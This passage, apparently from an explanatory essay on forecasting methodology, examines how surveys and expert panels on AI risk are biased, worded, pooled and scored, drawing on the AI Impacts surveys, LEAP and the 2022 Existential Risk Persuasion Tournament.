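The survey estimate would be 50 percent, which is 17 points too high, with a margin of error of 2 points for 2,778 answers. Inviting ten times as many people would reduce the margin of error but not the 17-point bias. The bias is the share of people who did not answer multiplied by the difference between those who answered and those who didn't (0.85 × 20), so doubling the response rate to 30 percent would only reduce it to 14 points if the difference stayed the same.

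Given the same numbers, such a bias would require people who hold the view to respond at a rate of 23 percent and everyone else at 11 percent. A critic who suspects a bias of this size has to explain why one group would be about twice as willing to answer.

A forum user called lilly, replying to Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), argued that many AI researchers do not seem very concerned about the risks of AI, so they may not have opened the survey, and that they would have answered differently from those who did. Lilly also noted that leading medical journals usually expect response rates above 60 percent, and suggested inviting fewer people and paying them more. The organisers replied that they had offered 100 dollars the year before and that it had not raised the response rate.

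The organisers checked for response bias by comparing random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, using public information about their careers. People in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66 percent as common. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to respond as the average invitee, and people in Asia were 84 percent as likely. Most of these traits had no significant connection with opinions about HLMI. Respondents educated in Asia expected it earlier and saw more risk, so correcting for their underrepresentation would make the results more alarming.

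AI Impacts adds several arguments:

- Fifteen percent is a normal rate for a survey of this size. One analysis of 199 surveys found a median of 26 percent, but surveys with over 20,000 invitations could expect about 10 percent. A more recent survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues was 53 percent larger and had a response rate of 4 percent.
- About 95 percent of those who started the survey reached the end, so people did not leave in large numbers when they saw questions about extinction.
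- Only 10 percent of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of machines smarter than humans, so committed safety researchers were probably a small minority.
- Respondents who had thought little or very little about those effects gave the same median chance of extinction or a similar disaster as the whole sample, 5 percent.

The last argument is the best one against the claim that worried enthusiasts produced the result, but it does not account for people who declined because they consider such questions pointless. For the 2024 edition, the organisers asked non-respondents for their reasons, but only 12 replied. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent what they expected such research to lead to. The comparison of careers is also inconclusive, because it covers traits that outsiders can look up, and these traits hardly predict opinions.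 Two groups could match on all of them and still disagree about risk.

A smaller bias than lilly suspected would also be enough to change the headline figure. In 2023, 58 percent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 percent or more. If 48 percent of non-respondents would have done the same, the true share is 49.5 percent and the true median is below 5 percent. This would happen if people who see a risk that high were only about 1.4 times as likely to respond as everyone else, which is a smaller imbalance than the one the organisers measured between industry and other researchers. Still, a true median of 2 or 3 percent would be enough to refute the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried, which is AI Impacts' main purpose.

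Medians can exaggerate changes too, because many people answer in round numbers. Portfolio reports that the median chance of extinction or a similar disaster doubled from 5 percent in 2023 to 10 percent in 2024. But the share of respondents who gave at least 10 percent rose only from about 47 to 51 percent. Because that share passed half, the median jumped to the next round number. A small difference in who responded could have caused the rise, especially since the response rate fell from 15 to 10 percent.

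### Extinction as a percentage or as odds

People may say "5 percent" when they mean "very unlikely". In a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues discuss, college graduates estimated the risk that AI would cause human extinction. When they answered in percent, the median was 5 percent. Another version of the question gave examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median was then 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

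The choice of respondents made a smaller difference in the same research project. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent, about eight times as high.

AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents have the same problem. Someone who thinks the chance is 0.0001 percent and feels they must enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10 percent or more, which can hardly be a clumsy way to express a tiny number. People who had thought a lot about the subject, and so had probably seen other examples of rare events, gave similar or somewhat higher answers.

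These arguments work for people who have a definite number in mind. Karger's result suggests that many people don't, and that they form one from cues in the question. The odds version changed both the format and the examples, so it is unclear which lowered the answers. The lightning example may have pulled people towards tiny numbers, just as a percentage scale pulls them towards whole numbers. We therefore can't conclude that the lower answer is the true belief. AI Impacts could randomly assign researchers to answer in percentages or odds, with or without examples, and test whether training in mathematics protects them from the effect.

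In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 47 percent of those asked about extinction or severe disempowerment from AI put the chance at 10 percent or more. In a different random group, asked only about such disasters caused by humans' inability to control AI, the share was 51 percent. The second risk is part of the first, so it cannot be more likely. The difference is small enough to be chance, but describing a cause may also make a disaster easier to imagine.

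### A forecast of opinions reported as a probability

The organisers can also misread a good answer. The first survey by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at that time, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert predicted that 23 percent would choose rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress.

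But a forecast share of opinion is not a probability. Suppose Gita thinks there is a 23 percent chance of progress so fast that every panellist will choose "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. On average she expects 23 percent of the panel to choose it. Hugo is sure that progress will be moderate, and equally sure that 23 percent of the panel will call it rapid anyway. Both answer 23 percent, although Hugo thinks rapid progress will not happen. In general,

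Expected share = P(rapid) × share choosing "rapid" if it happens + P(not rapid) × share choosing "rapid" if it does not

The organisers know only the left side. They could work out P(rapid) if the panel were certain to be unanimous, but vague scenarios make unanimity unlikely.

The institute corrected the wording after several people, including a forum user called titotal, criticised it. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, both the announcement and the report by Murphy and colleagues now say that the average expert expects 23 percent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

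Asking about panellists' opinions made sense because no statistic will show which of three broad descriptions best fits the world of 2030, but the institute can count panellists' votes and reward those who predicted them well. It could have kept this advantage and obtained a real probability by asking how likely "rapid" was to get the most votes.

Critics also objected to the choice of scenarios. Even in the slow scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. People who expected less progress had to choose "slow" as the nearest option. One author replied that "best match" was meant to cover such cases, and that more options would have made the survey longer. That is reasonable as far as respondents are concerned, but a reader who sees only the label "slow" may not realise how much progress it includes.

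### A checklist for judging a survey

1. **Sampling frame:** Who could have received an invitation, and which relevant people could not?
2. **Response:** How many people were invited, how many answered, and how many answers did the organisers remove?
3. **Invitation:** Could people guess the subject and decide to take part because of their opinions?
4. **Non-respondents:** How different would they have to be to change the conclusion, and did anyone compare them with the respondents?
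5. **Number per question:** How many people answered this particular question, and how many were in each subgroup?
6. **Wording:** What exactly did people read, including definitions, examples and the questions just before?
7. **Other versions:** Did random groups see a different wording, and how much did their answers differ?
8. **Reporting:** Does the published sentence match the question, and would a distribution show something that the median hides?
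9. **Date:** When did people answer, and what has happened since?
10. **Independence:** Do the respondents come from enough different backgrounds for their errors to differ?

A survey from October 2026 shows how to use the list. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report. Of these, 22 percent said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) already existed, and another 24 percent expected it within two years. Readers could too easily conclude from these figures that researchers have brought their dates forward by more than a decade since the AI Impacts survey of December 2024.

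Researchers may well expect human-level AI sooner than they did in 2024, but the Cybernews survey doesn't show this. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, a much lower bar than the earlier standard of doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The sampling frames also differ, since Cybernews accepted authors of papers that had not been peer reviewed. Even if the 103 respondents were a random sample of such authors, the 22 percent figure would have a margin of error of 8 points, and any bias in who took part would add further error. Showing that expectations have changed would require putting the old questions to a new sample from the old frame.

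## Combining answers when respondents are divided

A survey or panel usually has one headline number, which the organiser gets by applying an aggregation rule to the answers. Combining answers is generally worthwhile. In a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, the median of the participants' short-range forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than their individual forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Any reasonable rule gives about the same result when respondents more or less agree, but when they are as divided as people are over the dangers of AI, the choice of rule can matter more than anything the organiser did earlier. The organiser still has to choose a rule even if suitable seed questions exist for weighting the respondents.

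### Four pooling rules

Someone who takes the arithmetic mean of the answers acts as if one respondent, picked at random, is right. Differences between small probabilities barely change the mean. In an example from *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), two people answer 1 and 10 percent, for a mean of 5.5 percent. If the lower answer is 0.1 percent instead, the mean is still 5.05 percent, although that respondent thinks the event ten times less likely.

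The median is the middle answer when the answers are ranked, so an absurdly high answer affects it no more than a slightly high one. This helps if extreme answers are mostly mistakes, but hurts if they come from the people who know most. The median works best when many answers lie near the middle.

To calculate the geometric mean of odds, the analyst first turns each probability p into odds:

Odds = p / (1 − p)

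To take the geometric mean of odds, the analyst multiplies the odds of all n respondents, takes the nth root, and converts the result back into a probability by dividing it by one plus itself. In Adamczewski's example, this gives 3.2 percent for the first pair of answers and 1.0 percent for the second. An advantage of this rule is that if news makes every respondent double their odds, the combined odds double too, so it makes no difference whether the analyst combines the answers before or after the news. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities lacks this property. But the geometric mean of odds does not discount extreme answers, and a single answer of 0 percent makes the combined result 0.

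For a date or a quantity, the analyst can combine whole probability distributions instead of single answers. The usual method is to average the respondents' probabilities at each date or value. If half of the respondents give a 90 percent chance that something will happen by 2050 and the other half give 10 percent, the pooled chance is 50 percent. The result is a wide distribution that includes both each respondent's uncertainty and the disagreement among respondents. This method again treats every respondent as equally likely to be right.

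### Two camps of eleven

Suppose 22 people estimate the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Eleven say 20 percent and eleven say 0.12 percent. These were the final medians of the two sides in a 2023 study, although answers within each side varied. The next table shows the combined result and how it changes when one more person joins either side.

| Rule | 11 and 11 | One more at 20 percent | One more at 0.12 percent |
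|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.1 percent | 10.5 percent | 9.6 percent |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.7 percent | 1.9 percent | 1.5 percent |
| Median | 10.1 percent, by convention | 20 percent | 0.12 percent |

For the geometric mean, the odds are 0.25 and 0.0012, and the square root of their product is 0.0173, a probability of 1.7 percent. With an even number of people, any value between the two middle answers is a median, and analysts conventionally take the midpoint. A twenty-third person's reply would then move the median into one camp, and the headline figure could differ by a factor of more than 160 depending on which camp that person joined.

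The mean answer in this group is 10 percent, but half of its members think the danger is twice as large as that, and the other half think it is more than 80 times smaller. A reader who sees only the mean will probably imagine a group of moderately worried people who all answered 10 percent. The two groups would need different treatment, because new evidence might move the moderate people a little in either direction, whereas one side of the divided group must be badly wrong.

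The mean is still the right figure for some purposes. A government that considers both camps equally likely to be right, and wants to know the expected number of deaths, should calculate with 10 percent. The geometric mean of odds makes sense only if the sceptics mean 0.12 percent literally and not just "very unlikely". If they had said 0.012 percent, the geometric mean would have fallen from 1.7 to 0.5 percent, while the mean would hardly have changed. Members of the public lowered their answers by much more than a factor of ten when a survey asked for odds instead of percentages, so differences between tiny numbers are an unreliable basis for a combined estimate.

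### How the rule changes AI Impacts' dates

Adamczewski re-analysed AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers to see how much the published dates depended on the analysts' choices. The original analysts had fitted a gamma distribution to each respondent's three pairs of year and probability, then taken the mean of the resulting curves for every year.

A gamma distribution has two adjustable parameters, so it can pass through two of the points but usually not all three. One respondent gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98 percent. Adamczewski judged more than 15 percent of the fits to be extremely poor. He replaced them with curves that match every point exactly, and the combined result barely changed. The bad fits were apparently too few, or their errors too varied, to affect it much.

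The pooling rule had a much larger effect. In all the cases he compared, the median gave lower probabilities than the mean for early years and higher ones for late years. One minority expects rapid progress, which raises the mean for early years, and another doubts that full automation will ever come, which lowers it for late years. The median ignores how extreme these minorities are and makes the group look more certain.

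| Analysis | 20 percent chance by | 50 percent chance by | 80 percent chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Tasks and occupations together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The second row comes from Adamczewski's calculation, which puts the even-chance year for occupations slightly earlier than the 2116 that AI Impacts published. The year 2843 shows how strongly a sceptical minority can affect a mean. If 21 percent of respondents think something will never happen, the mean probability cannot reach 80 percent for any year, even if everyone else is certain it will happen tomorrow.

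Most of the 26-year difference between the headline dates in the table, 2047 and 2073, comes from Adamczewski's decision to treat the questions about tasks and occupations as two versions of one question and weight them equally. His use of the median mainly changed the early and late dates. For each question separately, his method gives nearly the same even-chance year as the original one.

He merges the questions because he thinks readers remember only one number and tend to pick the earlier one. He looked at 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one also gave the date for occupations. His complaint is fair, but 2073 is a compromise between two groups of answers that are decades apart, so it has the same weakness as the 10 percent in the earlier example. An organiser can prevent selective quotation just as well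 by putting both dates in the same sentence.

Adamczewski used the median to combine answers, though he has very little confidence that it is better than the mean. He chose it partly because, unlike the mean, it gives the same curve whether the analyst combines probabilities for a given year or years for a given probability. A few enormous answers can also make a mean of years absurd. Among respondents who named the year in which all occupations would have an even chance of being automatable, the median answer was 70 years away, but such answers pushed the mean to about 784,000 years. He could not use the geometric mean of odds because many respondents had answered 0 or 100 percent.

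Adamczewski could apply the geometric mean of odds after replacing extreme answers with milder ones. When he raised every probability below 10 percent to 10 percent and lowered every probability above 90 percent to 90 percent, the result roughly matched the ordinary mean. Using the ordinary mean in this survey therefore amounts to ignoring the difference between "10 percent" and "practically impossible". He finds that hard to justify, because the survey asked half of the respondents for the years by which they thought the probability would reach 10 and 90 percent.

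Adamczewski's most useful change is to show the range of answers from the middle half of respondents. Earlier charts had a narrow band around the average curve, which showed how precisely the survey had measured the average. A casual reader could mistake it for the range of opinion, but a band containing 95 percent of the individual curves would have covered almost the whole chart. For full automation by 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1 to 60 percent. For the automation of all occupations by 2080 or 2100, the answers formed two large clusters, near 0 and near 100 percent, and the mean fell between them, where there were few answers.

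### Uncertainty within people and between them

A wide pooled distribution can mean that everyone is unsure or that confident people disagree. Murphy and colleagues separated the two in LEAP's forecasts. Across all questions on which the experts could express uncertainty, 49 percent of the variation came from each expert's own uncertainty and 51 percent from disagreement between experts.

The standard way to calculate such a split uses a rule about variances, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean:

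Total variance = average of the respondents' own variances + variance of the respondents' means

Suppose Ida and Jonas forecast the share of work hours that AI will assist in 2030. Ida expects 12 percent and Jonas 24 percent, each with a standard deviation of 6 points, so the average variance within respondents is 36. Their means are each 6 points from the overall mean of 18, so the variance between respondents is also 36, and the total variance is 72.

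LEAP's respondents typically give three percentiles for a quantity, so an analyst must assume the shape of the rest of each distribution to calculate its variance. The tails matter a lot because variance squares distances from the mean. If LEAP's experts make their ranges too narrow, as most people do, the share of variance within respondents should be larger than 49 percent.

The split limits what debate could achieve. If the experts came to agree completely on their central forecasts but stayed as uncertain as before, 49 percent of the variance would remain. The standard deviation of the pooled distribution would shrink by only 30 percent, since the square root of 0.49 is 0.7. Narrowing the distribution further would require better evidence about the future, which perhaps nobody on the panel has.

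The average also hides some sharp disagreements. One question was what share of revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered with AI. The top quarter of experts expected more than half, and the bottom quarter expected less than 10 percent.

### The 2022 persuasion tournament

An organiser may prefer to reduce a disagreement before combining the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute attempted this in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were about half superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear weapons, climate change or biological threats. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the design to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. There were four stages:

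1. Participants made their own forecasts without seeing anyone else's.
2. They joined teams of people like themselves, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams, whose members debated and revised again.
4. Each team saw the forecasts of the other teams and could make final changes.

At every stage, participants also explained their reasoning in writing. The organisers set money aside to pay for accurate short-range forecasts in 2024 and 2030. They also gave cash prizes to the participants whose teammates found their comments and explanations most useful. For events after 2030, they rewarded participants for predicting what others in the tournament would say.

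The debate brought the groups only slightly closer. Before it, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.5 percent. Afterward, the medians were 3 and 0.38 percent. The gap had narrowed from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times.

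Even this movement may not be due to persuasion. Karger says that news about AI safety during those months could have reassured the experts, and he does not trust the statistical significance of the change. Dropout could also explain it. According to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 51 percent of the experts left the tournament early, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. If the most worried experts were more likely to leave, the median would have fallen even if nobody changed their mind.

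Both groups put the risk of extinction from asteroids and other natural causes at about 0.004 percent, so the experts were not simply careless with small probabilities. Natural risks have a long record to consult, and the groups disagreed only about risks without one.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants stayed divided after four months because they looked for confirmation of what they already believed. Carefully weighing each other's evidence should have moved them closer together. Looking for confirmation would keep them apart, especially on questions so distant that they need not fear an embarrassing result. In support of this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

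Participants also blamed the format. The blog Astral Codex Ten quotes Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters more worried about AI, who thought 59 questions spread the debate too thinly. He wanted to concentrate on a few central issues, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. Others complained that they debated in written comments with mostly anonymous teammates and sometimes waited more than a week for a reply. These complaints are compatible with Karger and colleagues' explanation, since a slow exchange of comments makes it easy to avoid an awkward argument. Trying a more intensive format could show how much the design was to blame.

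### Looking for questions that would change minds

The institute tried such a format in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical, nine of them superforecasters. They read background material, discussed it online and talked in video calls over eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. In the project, "existential catastrophe" meant human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover.

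According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Argument explains only part of these changes, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to the attention that politicians and the public began giving AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the remaining gap, because both sides could summarise each other's arguments well.

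The participants' main task was to find cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by about 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The next table shows how such a question works for two invented participants, one of whom, Leo, has figures close to those of the real sceptics.

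| | Risk now | Chance of a "yes" | Risk after a "yes" | Risk after a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karin | 25 percent | 50 percent | 30 percent | 20 percent |
| Leo | 0.1 percent | 1 percent | 1 percent | 0.09 percent |

The gap between them is now 24.9 points. Leo is almost sure of a "no", which would reassure Karin, so he expects the gap to shrink to about 20 points. Karin thinks a "yes" is quite possible, but it would raise Leo's estimate by less than one point, so she expects the gap to shrink only to 24.5 points. Each expects most of the change to come from the other. If they agreed on the chance of a "yes", neither could expect the gap to shrink at all, because a consistent person's estimate today is the average of the estimates they might hold after learning the answer. A useful crux must therefore be a question whose answer people disagree about and would change their minds over.

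The best real crux, on the same subject, would have narrowed the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 to 21.5 points, about 5 percent. Adding the effects of several cruxes would not give a reliable total, because their answers are probably related and the organisers did not ask how. Familiar topics such as the near-term economic effects of AI were even less useful. The two sides also wanted different evidence. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about whether researchers could make AI systems pursue the right goals, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and actual demonstrations of AI seeking power.

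The two groups seem to disagree mainly about what happens after 2030. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by a median year of 2045, compared with 2450 for the sceptics. When the question covered the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a large fall in population or well-being, the concerned group put the risk at 40 percent and the sceptics at 30 percent. The broader definition explains part of this agreement, but the similar estimates also suggest that many sceptics expect the danger later instead of ruling it out.

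The participants attributed some of their disagreement to different general views of the world. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from the extinction of large animals after humans arrived. Nothing that happens before 2030 is likely to show which starting point is better.

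### Conditional trees

A crux shows how the answer to one question would change a forecast. A conditional tree combines several cruxes, so that each answer leads to a further question. A Forecasting Research Institute project builds such trees from AI experts' forecasts to find the questions that reveal most about AI risk.

Karin's forecast could be the beginning of one. If the evaluator finds dangerous abilities, the next question might be whether the major powers sign a binding treaty by 2040. Karin gives the treaty a 40 percent chance in that case, and puts the risk at 15 percent with it and 40 percent without it. Her risk after a "yes" is

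0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 40 = 30 percent

If the evaluator finds nothing, her estimate of the risk is 20 percent. She thinks both answers are equally likely, so her overall estimate is the average, 25 percent. If Leo fills in the same tree, the organiser can see whether they disagree about the abilities, the treaty or what would follow. Everyone's revised estimates are on record before the answer arrives, which makes it harder to explain away.

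Trees can also expose inconsistent forecasts. After the 2022 tournament, the organisers asked participants how likely extinction would be if AGI arrived by 2070. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median was 1 percent, while the same people's median without that condition was 0.225 percent. Together these figures imply at most a 22.5 percent chance of AGI by 2070, since a higher chance would push the overall risk above 0.225 percent. Yet the superforecasters' median date for advanced AI in the tournament was 2060. The definitions differed, and a group's medians can conflict even when each member's forecasts are consistent. But an organiser who noticed the conflict during the tournament could have asked each person to resolve it.

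The main drawback of these trees is their size. A tree with ten yes-or-no questions in a row has 1,024 endpoints, and few people can picture a world that differs from ours in ten specified ways. An organiser therefore has to keep trees short and concentrate the questions on the branches where the camps differ most.

### Scoring people by how well they predict others

Ordinary tournaments reward accuracy, but a reward that arrives in 2100 gives forecasters little reason to work harder today. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that such tournaments are poorly suited to questions about existential risk because feedback comes too slowly and good early indicators are hard to find. The 2022 tournament therefore used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions. Each participant gave a personal forecast, which earned nothing, and also predicted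 what the superforecasters and the experts would say. The organisers could score the predictions about these two groups as soon as the tournament ended.

Asking people to predict a careful group's answers is meant to make them look for the considerations that group would find. Karger describes a test in which 1,500 members of the public answered questions that resolved soon. One third received no reward for accuracy, one third were paid for being close to the truth, and one third were paid for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the unpaid group.

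This worked because the superforecasters were good at that kind of question. If the target group shares a mistake, the method rewards participants for predicting it and gives anyone who knows better a reason not to say so. Reciprocal scoring can still encourage people to think hard about a question as distant as 2100, but no group has a record of accurate forecasts that far ahead, so the scores do not show who is right.

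The tournament shows the danger of weighting participants by how well they predicted each other's forecasts. Participants with higher scores gave lower estimates of risk. The top-scoring fifth of the AI experts, which was only five people, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.24 percent, compared with 3 percent for all the AI experts. Superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar points out that they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with each other. Giving more weight to high scorers would have lowered the combined estimate partly because some participants knew each other.

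### What to publish

The first thing to publish is the distribution of the answers, or at least the quartiles. For example, LEAP asked experts how likely AI is to solve or substantially help to solve one of the most famous open problems in mathematics by 2040. The median answer was 60 percent, which doesn't show that a quarter of the experts gave more than 81 percent and another quarter less than 30.

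If the answers form camps, the report should give a separate figure for each camp, along with its size and how its members were chosen. The organisers of the 2023 collaboration deliberately chose equal numbers of concerned and sceptical people, so none of the three combined figures in the table of 22 people is an estimate of what any profession thinks. The report should also give respondents' reasons beside the figures, because "AI will be dangerous, but not this century" and "AI will never be dangerous" can produce the same low number for 2100 but call for different policies.

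The organiser can then report the combined result under at least two rules and say which one decides the matter. Suppose a safety measure is worth its cost only if the risk of catastrophe is above 1 percent. For the 22 people, the mean of 10 percent and the geometric mean of 1.7 percent are above that threshold, but the sceptics' figure is below it, so the decision depends on how much weight the sceptics deserve. If the measure were cheap enough to be worthwhile at a risk of 0.05 percent, both camps should support it and the choice of rule would not matter.

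Karger recommends this kind of check to anyone who uses the tournament's forecasts, and some decisions pass it. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra 10,000 dollars, or the time of 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity, both the experts and the superforecasters gave the largest share to AI.

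## Checking methods and respondents against what happened

Once a forecast date has passed, anyone can check the published answers against the outcome. But one outcome is weak evidence about the method. To find out whether one method works better than another, researchers have to ask the same questions of groups using different methods, with enough groups and questions to rule out luck.

### Experiments that compare methods

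Most such experiments use questions with known answers, because researchers can score them at once. *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed the experiments on Delphi up to that time. In 12 studies, Delphi groups were more accurate than the simple average of people who never communicated; they were less accurate in two and about equal in two. They did better than ordinary meetings in five studies, worse in one and about the same in two. They had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures. Many of the participants were students who answered general-knowledge questions and saw only medians or similar statistics between rounds, so the results may understate how accurate Delphi can be when specialists exchange reasons.

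*Comparing Face-to-Face Meetings, Nominal Groups, Delphi and Prediction Markets on an Estimation Task* (Graefe and Armstrong, 2011) tested four methods. In a nominal group, people write down their answers alone, discuss them in person and then answer again privately, much as in IDEA. In a prediction market, they trade contracts whose final value depends on the right answer, and the price is the group's estimate. The 227 participants formed 11 groups for each method, and each group estimated ten percentages.

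Overall, the four methods did not differ significantly in accuracy. Delphi matched ordinary meetings on eight questions and beat them on two, while the markets never beat the meetings and did worse on three. All three structured methods improved on people's first estimates, but only Delphi was more accurate than the average of those estimates. Participants were least satisfied with the markets and found them the most difficult.

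With 11 groups per method, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the methods. The task also didn't require anyone to contribute knowledge that the others lacked. Forecasts about AI depend on such contributions, so the experiment doesn't show which method best combines what an engineer and an economist know.

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) reports a comparison of methods on real events, which Philip Tetlock and other researchers ran in the US intelligence tournament. They randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to prediction markets or to "prediction polls", in which people stated probabilities alone or in teams, and had them forecast 261 events over two seasons. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll answers. But team polls beat the markets after the researchers gave more weight to recent answers and to people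 with good records, and adjusted the combined probabilities for their usual miscalibration. The polls' advantage was largest early in long-running questions, which is encouraging for anyone who needs a forecast far in advance.

Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015) reports that ordinary teams were about 10 percent more accurate than the crowd's average, markets were about 20 percent more accurate than ordinary teams, and teams of superforecasters were 15 to 30 percent more accurate than markets. The last comparison changes the people as well as the method, and a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues suggests how much the people matter. In that study, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

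These experiments support structured methods over plain discussion, but they don't establish a ranking among the structured methods. They cover only factual questions and events within about a year. No experiment has compared methods on a question like the arrival of human-level AI, because nobody could have scored the forecasts yet.

### What a test of morphological models would measure

None of these experiments included general morphological analysis (GMA). A morphological model gives no probabilities, so researchers would have to score it on which configurations it excludes, and allow for how many. In the small model of AI futures, the group kept 13 of 18 configurations. Choosing 13 at random would include the real outcome 72 percent of the time, so a single outcome inside the set is very little evidence of skill.

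A fair test would need many groups and problems whose outcomes appear within a year or two. Each group would build a model, and researchers would compare how often the models excluded the actual outcome with how often excluding the same number of configurations at random would have done so. Delphi panels could take the same test by choosing, say, the 13 most plausible configurations. Researchers would also have to record important events that a model could not represent because it had no dimension for them. Otherwise a group could score well by choosing only safe, uninteresting dimensions.

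Written scenarios are easier to check if they contain dates and numbers. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes AI developing very rapidly up to the end of 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this preliminary figure to about 75 percent.

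Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading work from their own organisation, and the grade depends partly on how they grouped the predictions. They averaged by category, but averaging the individual predictions would have given 75 percent at the time of the first assessment. Readers can still dispute these figures because the scenario made definite claims. The four stories that Kilian and colleagues wrote from their survey offer much less to check, since even the earliest allows human-level AI to arrive at any time before 2042.

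### Thirty-eight questions from the persuasion tournament

The 2022 persuasion tournament is the most systematic test so far of which respondents forecast AI well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions about AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons, all with answers known by mid-2025.

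Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found a statistically insignificant gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would rank at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

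However, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than their individual forecasts. It did not beat the trend rule either, but there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule.

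This is another reason for an organiser to extrapolate first and ask experts to justify any departure. But the rules cannot replace a panel when there is no past series to extend, as with a new law or an untried type of attack.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The next table shows the probability each group gave to what happened. MATH consists of competition problems in mathematics, MMLU of exam questions from many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts.

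| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH | 21.4 percent | 9.3 percent |
| The score AI reached on MMLU | 25 percent | 7.2 percent |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY | 43.5 percent | 20.1 percent |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6 percent | 2.3 percent |
| Average | 24.6 percent | 9.7 percent |

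If we treat these as four yes-or-no questions, the experts' Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. The experts did better, but both groups scored far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50 percent every time.

### Why the experts led on AI but not overall

The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were equally accurate overall because the experts expected more technological change, which made their forecasts worse in other fields. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the experts' median forecast was $3.50 and the superforecasters' was $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts forecast 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million.

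The AI results also have a limited effect on an average over all the questions. On the four outcomes in the table, the experts' Brier score was better by about 0.24. Spread over 38 questions, that amounts to

4 × 0.24 / 38 = 0.025

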